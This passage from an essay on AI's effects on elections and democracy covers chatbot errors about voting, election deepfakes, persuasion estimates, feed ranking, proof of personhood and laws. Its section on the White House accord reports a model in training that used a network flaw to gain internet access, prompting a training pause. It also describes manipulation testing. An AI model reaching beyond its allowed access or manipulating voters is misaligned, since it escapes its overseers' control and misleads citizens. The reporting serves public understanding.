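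A third study, by the start-up Forum AI, found at least one factual error in almost 40 per cent of chatbots' answers to election questions, according to AFP. This looks much worse than the other two studies' results, but part of the reason may be that long answers give a chatbot more chances to make a mistake. If an answer contains ten claims and each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. So the same chatbot could look reliable when researchers check one fact per answer and unreliable when they check every sentence. This may not explain the whole difference, because Forum AI also found that chatbots made more mistakes about voting procedures than about candidates. Gemini, for instance, gave election day as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

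The most serious errors are those that could make someone lose their vote. If everyone in Pew's 8 per cent asked one question about voting procedures, and 5.9 per cent of the answers were seriously misleading, about 0.5 per cent of adults would receive such an answer (0.08 × 0.059). The number who lost their vote would probably be much smaller, since most users wanted to know about candidates or issues, and some would check the answer or vote in person. Chatbots don't make checking easy, though. States United Democracy Center (2026), an American group that works on election rules, tested nearly 1,000 AI answers and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

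These mistakes fit the by-product case better than the advertisements do, because nobody wanted to give voters the wrong date. They can also affect equal voice. Greene found that answers were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so a Spanish-speaking voter who relied on a chatbot was more likely to be misinformed, even if it favoured neither party.

### Familiar conspiracy theories and new fakes

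Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether six chatbots would support false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by non-citizens. The claims were based on social media posts by election deniers. None of the chatbots endorsed them, even under pressure (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*), but they did make smaller errors. For example, Claude correctly denied that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

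The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, reported similar results in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). No model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 per cent of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging replies to 22 per cent of them and Gemini to 18 per cent.

Both sets of tests used claims that fact-checkers had already examined many times, and chatbots were less reliable with a new claim. In late October a video, probably altered with AI, appeared to show a former student accusing Talarico of sexual misconduct. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the false accusation when the monitoring company NewsGuard asked about it. By the time AFP ran the test again, fact-checkers had debunked the video and the tools cited their work. If a falsehood came out two days before a vote, these tools could repeat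 it to voters before fact-checkers had debunked it.

The Brennan Center also tested image, video and audio tools. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing postal ballots into a drop box and an official-looking memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to recognise the fakes, sometimes even those they had made themselves. The centre repeated its tests on six image generators in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concluded that only one company had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered requests for fake evidence of fraud with cartoons, while Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures.

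The tests measure what a determined user could produce, not how many people would see a fake or believe it. In the midterms, plenty of AI material failed to convince people. One Dallas voter told KPBS he remembered thinking an advertisement was "so clearly fake" but could not recall anything else about it.

### From one conversation to a national average

Laboratory experiments show that a chatbot can move a person's opinion by 10 points or more on a 100-point scale. The effect on a country also depends on how many people have such a conversation. If a share u of voters use chatbots for election information, a share p of those users meet persuasion, and each persuasive conversation moves opinion by e points, the average shift is

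shift = u × p × e

Pew's 8 per cent can stand in for u, although it covers all adults, not just voters. No survey has measured p, so its values in the table are guesses. In every row, e is 10 points.

| Use chatbots for election information | Of these, meet persuasion | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 0.04 |
| 15% | 5% | 0.075 |
| 40% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 |

The last shift is more than 60 times as large as the first, although each conversation is equally persuasive in both rows. The estimate for 2026 is small because few people sought election information from chatbots and, on these assumptions, few of those people encountered persuasion. If both shares rise, the effect grows quickly even if the technology doesn't improve. In the experiments, opinions of presidential candidates moved by only about 3 points, and using that figure would reduce the shift in the last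 row to 0.75.

These are points on an opinion scale, not votes. Even if 0.04 per cent of voters did switch sides, that would decide only extremely close contests. In an electorate of 6 million, it would be 2,400 people. Nearly 6 million people voted in Florida in 2000, and George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

The formula also assumes that all the persuasion pushes in the same direction, but rival campaigns' chatbots would partly cancel each other out. If 60 per cent of the persuasion favoured one side and 40 per cent the other, the 2.5 points in the last row would shrink to 0.5. A slant shared by all the popular assistants would not be cancelled out in this way.

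Averages can hide effects on particular groups and contests. Caucus AI found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to use chatbots, so any influence would be concentrated among them. Voters may also rely on chatbots more when they know little about the choice. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) reports that Californians had 14 ballot propositions to research. The formula does not include how quickly persuasion fades. Including it would lower the estimate for conversations held months before the vote. The formula also leaves out voters who are given wrong deadlines, people who become less sure that any information is true, and the conversations persuaded voters then have with friends.

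### Evidence from Scotland and Romania

Research outside the United States is less extensive. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the British think tank Demos spent one day, 27 March, testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika, according to the online article *The New Election Threat*. A one-day test can reveal wrong answers, but it can't show how many Scots received them or whether anyone voted differently as a result.

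Romania is a more serious case because its Constitutional Court annulled the first-round result of a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won that round in November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. His videos had spread widely on TikTok, whose ranking system chooses most of what users watch. The court ruled in December, after the government released intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign on the platform.

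The case shows that concern about a feed can stop an election even when the feed's effect on voters is unknown. Nobody has established how many of Georgescu's votes came from TikTok's ranking, how many from coordinated accounts and how many from anger at the established parties. The annulment itself also harmed democracy, since it discarded millions of valid votes.

### The sceptics' case

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intention to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from government reprisals. They judged that someone could have made similar deceptive material cheaply without AI,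 by editing a video or hiring an actor. They concluded that the main problem is people's demand for claims that support what they already believe, and that cheaper production does little to change that demand.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, made a related argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). Voters have limited time and attention, so a thousand more false articles mostly compete with one another and with everything else online. Party loyalty and personal experience also limit what any message can achieve. The midterms fit this argument fairly well, since campaigns bought far more AI advertising than before without any obvious effect.

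But a collection of known deepfakes leaves out unnoticed ones and private conversations with chatbots. Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of costs also applies better to a single video than to a conversation. One actor can impersonate a candidate in a video, but no campaign could afford enough skilled people to discuss policy with every voter for ten minutes. Experiments since 2024 have therefore weakened the argument that AI adds little to older methods of persuasion. The argument about attention still stands, because researchers paid participants for their time, whereas most voters ignore a campaign's texts.

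### Losses of trust that results would miss

Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results don't measure. Fakes contribute to that loss by making genuine evidence easier to dismiss. A party can win by a landslide, as the Democrats did, while more citizens come to doubt what they see and hear.

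If this reply is right, no single election can count as evidence against the concern, so the reply needs a different test. Repeated surveys could provide one, but slow changes are hard to detect. Suppose trust in elections falls by half a percentage point a year. Even between two surveys the size of Pew's in October, chance alone could easily produce a difference of nearly two points. The decline would take about four years to stand out from chance, and after 20 years it would amount to 10 points.

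Surveys so far don't show a collapse in trust. Before the midterms, most voters expected the elections to be well run, according to Pew Research Center's *What's your civic personality?* (2026). Afterwards, half of Americans said they had found it easy to tell which election information was true. Democrats, whose party had just won, were more likely to say so than Republicans. If people feel better informed when they like the result, a fall in trust among the losing party's voters may have nothing to do with AI.

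About 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading AI-generated audio or video had affected the midterms, according to a University of California San Diego survey reported by KPBS. That figure doesn't show that deepfakes had this effect. But fear can itself reduce trust, and warnings about AI may add to that fear. Bode and Groome describe survey data in which election officials' main worries included the possibility that AI-generated content would undermine public trust in elections.

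Factors other than AI also reduce trust. Larry Norden, a vice president at the Brennan Center, said in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that conspiracy theories spread more easily as traditional media lost their role as gatekeepers. He also blamed the president and his administration for repeating falsehoods about elections and for cutting federal support to the officials who run them. If trust fell between 2024 and 2028, researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of these other causes.

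### A democratic decline with earlier roots

The same difficulty arises with the decline of democracy worldwide. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based in Sweden, rates countries' political systems with the help of thousands of experts. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, summarises V-Dem's recent findings. By 2024, the level of democracy experienced by the average person had fallen to its 1985 level. Autocracies outnumbered democracies 91 to 88, for the first time in 20 years. Almost 40 per cent of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic, and only about 5 per cent in countries that were becoming more democratic. Since 2009, more people have lived in the first group of countries than in the second.

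The average gives each person equal weight. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, so a decline there affects the average far more than a decline in Hungary does. A few large countries can therefore account for most of a change in the average.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots can't have started the decline. Ranked feeds are harder to rule out by timing alone, because Facebook began sorting posts by popularity in 2009. But V-Dem researchers Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg dated the start of the present wave of autocratisation to 1994, a decade before Facebook existed. Many of the later setbacks have obvious offline causes. After 2010, Hungary's government used its two-thirds majority in parliament to rewrite the constitution. Soldiers overthrew the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023.

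Learning systems could still have made an existing decline worse. To find out, researchers need to compare places that received the same technology at different times. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, did this by combining maps of mobile internet coverage with surveys of more than 800,000 people in 116 countries. As coverage spread, approval of government fell, particularly where the state censored the press but not the internet. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them.

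This comes much closer to measuring an effect on whole countries than anything from the midterms, but the researchers measured the arrival of fast mobile internet, not of ranked feeds. Some of the lost approval was also not bad for democracy, because mobile internet helped people learn about real corruption. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to know when each platform changed its feed in each country, and the companies hold most of those records.

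## Laws, company rules and technical safeguards

Companies and governments have begun to restrain machine learning systems without waiting for proof that they have changed an election. They can act on the objective a model is trained to maximize, the model, the accounts that post content, the platform that carries it, or the institutions that oversee all of these. Changing the objective is the most direct remedy for unintended harm, while account checks and most deepfake laws target misuse.

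### Ranking for approval across political divides

A feed that ranks posts by total approval can put first a post that one party loves and the other detests. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 4 per cent of Republicans would approve of one post, and 30 per cent of each party would approve of another. With equal numbers of both, the first post wins by 32 per cent to 30. If the feed instead scores each post by its approval rate in the party that likes it less, an approach researchers call bridging-based ranking, the second post wins by 30 per cent to 4.

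X uses a version of it for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to other people's posts. Its software models each rating of a note as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the average rating, and i_u is how generously user u usually rates notes. The factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale learned from past ratings. This scale tends to match political leaning, so their product is high when the user and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that shared politics doesn't explain, and X shows a note to everyone only if i_n is high enough.

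Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested related ideas on whole feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants included a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

| Ranking system | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
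|---|---|---|
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
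| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five pooled | – | −0.027 |

Pooled together, the systems narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That equals about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarisation, but part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Diverse Approval, the system closest to the bridging idea, had no significant effect on its own, so the experiment is better evidence that changing a feed can reduce hostility than that cross-party approval is the right objective. Stray and colleagues found effects on only three of the ten outcomes they measured, so a result that passes the 5 per cent threshold calls for some caution.

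The commercial effect varied by platform. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, although Diverse Approval reduced use of X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers and changed only its users' feeds. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently.

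Bridging can also suppress a justified minority demand. In a segregated town, a post calling for integration might win approval from only one group, and the system would then rank it below uncontroversial posts. Someone could also exploit the method by running fake accounts on both sides that approve of the same posts.

### Tests for manipulation

Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it manipulates people. Google DeepMind (2026) measures efficacy (whether the model changes minds) and propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). In tests much like the persuasion experiments, some models are explicitly told to manipulate people and others are not. The runs without that instruction are more relevant to unintended harm, because they can show whether a model manipulates people without being asked.

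Such tests matter only if a bad result has consequences. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangers the company tests for. In the 2023 version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The most serious level of persuasion risk was a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would rely on its guidelines for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

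OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company must still respond even if society needs to respond too. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory matter.

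In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in a second document, published to meet new European legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a systemic risk. The company has set three levels of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch a customer who runs an influence operation, but it is less likely to detect a slight political slant in millions of ordinary answers, because no customer is doing anything wrong.

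The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model could mislead a million voters without causing either. Safety rules can therefore repeat the fault described in premise 2 by covering mainly the harms that people can count.

OpenAI's rules were still changing in late 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In October, OpenAI reorganised its behaviour guidelines around five values, including human agency, which means models should help users make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* adds that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

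Google's written policy goes further. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing such a model.

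This threshold is also exploratory, and it covers only misuse, so it is poorly suited to a model that manipulates voters as a by-product of its training. When Google weighs the risk, it may consider whether rival models already have the same ability and weaker safeguards, so one careless company could lower the standard for the others. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of such models, partly because it expects society to be able to defend itself against manipulation. The evidence on such defences is mixed, since warnings gave some protection against an arguing chatbot but none against slanted autocomplete. The newsletter frontierrisk objects in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

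### Proof that a person holds the account

Neither company's tests can stop an operator who uses a freely downloadable model to run thousands of false accounts. Proof of personhood is meant to limit the accounts instead. An issuer checks once, with an identity document or a body scan, that an applicant is a real person who has no credential yet, before issuing one. The applicant can then use cryptography to show a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. If the site allows one account per credential, nobody can open thousands of accounts without using other people's credentials.

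People could still sell or rent out their credentials. In the earlier example, an operator needed 200 fake supporters to create a tie among 1,000 real posters. If a credential rented for $20, that tie would cost $4,000, and a tie in a residents' group of 50 would cost $200. The check makes large operations more expensive but would hardly deter someone who wanted to sway a council consultation. It also doesn't show whether the credential's owner or an agent wrote the posts.

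Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that biometric checks threaten privacy. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency, to stop collecting data there. The harm to anonymous speech may be even greater. Dissidents and whistleblowers depend on anonymity, and a government that controlled the issuer could refuse them credentials or try to identify them. Schroeder and his colleagues prefer a compromise in which people post anonymously but are verified and periodically rechecked. This would protect dissidents and whistleblowers only as long as the cryptography and the issuer were trustworthy.

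### Signed recordings and unsigned witnesses

Provenance systems help people check where a file came from. Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or editing program adds a signed record of how a picture or video was made. If someone later alters the file, it no longer matches the signature. AI tools can also hide a watermark in what they produce. Neither method proves that a picture or video represents events honestly, and taking a screenshot or uploading the file to a platform that processes it can remove the signed record.

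A signature would help against the liar's dividend. In the earlier bribery example, once fakes became common, a video raised the probability of the minister's guilt to only 56 per cent. Suppose that half of all genuine videos carry a signature and that forgers can attach one to 5 per cent of fakes. A signed video then raises the probability to about 93 per cent, while an unsigned one raises it to about 40 per cent, less than before signatures existed.

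A witness who removes the signature to avoid being traced, or who owns an old phone, would therefore become less credible. Provenance helps established newspapers with modern equipment more than it helps people who film police violence in secret. A standard that let people sign a recording without naming themselves would reduce this disadvantage.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

A platform can also look for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too closely related to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring with public audits, using detectors that check whether posts are coordinated and where they come from, rather than whether they are true. Platforms would test the detectors against simulated swarms and could offer users "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts.

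Even an accurate detector can flag many real people as fake. Suppose that 1 per cent of a platform's 10 million accounts belong to swarms, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine accounts. It would flag 90,000 fake accounts and 99,000 real ones. Many of the real ones would probably belong to supporters of genuine protest movements, who also post similar things at the same moment. Swarms could make this worse by reporting opponents as fake or learning to imitate the timing of a real campaign. The researchers therefore aim to make manipulation harder rather than prevent it entirely.

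Another proposal is an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, civil society groups and international bodies that would share evidence and publish verified reports of influence operations. It would use limited, privacy-preserving data and have no power to punish anyone, but regulators could act on its reports. Nobody has tested the proposal. The observatory would depend for much of its data on platforms, which can profit from fake activity.

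Schroeder and colleagues suggest changing that incentive by denying revenue to posts spread by swarms and excluding rule-breaking platforms from advertising markets or app stores. The threat of removal from an app store would put strong pressure on platforms, but it would also give the few companies that run the stores more power over public debate.

### What European law requires

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into legal duties. The table includes the Council of Europe's treaty, which countries outside Europe can also join.

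| Instrument | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions | The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Names "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk to assess | Published on 10 July 2025; signing is voluntary |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Covers "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" | Has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 |
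| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 5 | Protects people's "ability to freely form opinions" | Opened for signature on 5 September 2024; needed five ratifications to take effect |

The AI Act covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so an operator can break the law without intending the distortion. But the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that gives a wrong voting deadline would probably not break this rule, because an error is not a manipulative technique. Most of the fact-filled persuasion in the experiments would probably not break it either, because the European Commission's guidelines allow lawful persuasion. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

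The Digital Services Act is better suited to addressing unintended harm. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their ranking systems create, whether or not anyone meant to cause harm. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The X experiment suggests that this option may come too late for many people, since switching the ranking off did not undo its effects.

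In December 2024, after Romania annulled its presidential vote, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was not about election risks. It penalised X for selling blue ticks that looked like proof of identity, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. Access to data may prove important for democracy. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms, which could help them measure effects that outsiders can't see.

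The Council of Europe convention requires governments to act on the concern raised in the ministers' 2019 declaration. But it lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies, and it sets no fines of its own.

### Deepfake laws in American states

By late 2025 more than half of US states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Most require a label, and a few forbid some deepfakes. A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result". Because such a law requires proof of intent, it applies only to misuse. In states that require only a label, a campaign can lawfully broadcast an invented scene if it adds the label.

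Courts have limited these laws too. California passed two in 2024 after the satirist Christopher Kohls published a parody video of Kamala Harris that imitated her voice. One law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, and the other restricted its distribution. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both, ruling that the first conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts and that the second violated freedom of speech. Earlier in the case, he had noted that the required label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

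### The White House accord and the training pauses

The US federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although the Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several AI companies under existing law.

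CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under deadlines set on 3 December, companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that access systems in unexpected ways. They could therefore reduce the risk of another Medicare or Hugging Face incident, but they do not address persuasion, political slant or feeds.

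eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. On 20 September, a model in training used a network flaw to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

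*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI also held back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra and now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. These decisions count against premise 4, because a company gave up time and probably money to correct a problem. But OpenAI chose when to stop and which evidence would justify starting again. And a stop within 35 seconds helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, which took about two months in the Medicare case.

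In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving the public more control through consultation on low-risk systems, citizen panels for medium-risk ones and binding joint decisions on high-risk ones, with a veto for affected groups. Chatbots aimed at voters would need an assessment that scores the severity of possible incidents. These proposals come closer to what republican thinkers such as Maas demand than having the company hire its own auditor. The scoring method still needs testing on real cases, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose legitimate representatives or make powerful companies comply.

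### When governments police manipulation

Governments can use laws against manipulation to punish their opponents. Politicians benefit from some kinds of misleading speech and suffer from others, so they are poor judges of which to suppress. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections, and it was first used against a post by an opposition politician. "Manipulation" is even harder to define than falsehood, because ordinary campaigning also appeals to fear, loyalty and hope.

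Schroeder and colleagues accept that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. Their main reply is to regulate conduct, such as one operator posing as a thousand citizens, rather than opinions. No official would then have to judge what is true, and a court could examine evidence about who controlled an account. But a government could still describe a well-organised protest as a swarm, and the detector in the example above would flag 99,000 genuine accounts for it to accuse. The power to act on such findings would be safer with courts and independent bodies than with ministers, especially if people could appeal before losing their accounts.

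The researchers are more worried about one of their own suggestions, which is to use AI agents to answer manipulation with openly labelled counter-messages. A government could use such agents to drown out critics. The researchers would therefore permit them only under independent oversight and public criteria, and only where investigators had verified a manipulation operation.

Requiring disclosure restricts speech less than removing posts does, but can still restrict it. When EU rules on the transparency of political advertising took full effect in October 2025, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU instead of complying. New parties, which lack the followings of well-known politicians, lost a cheap way to reach voters.
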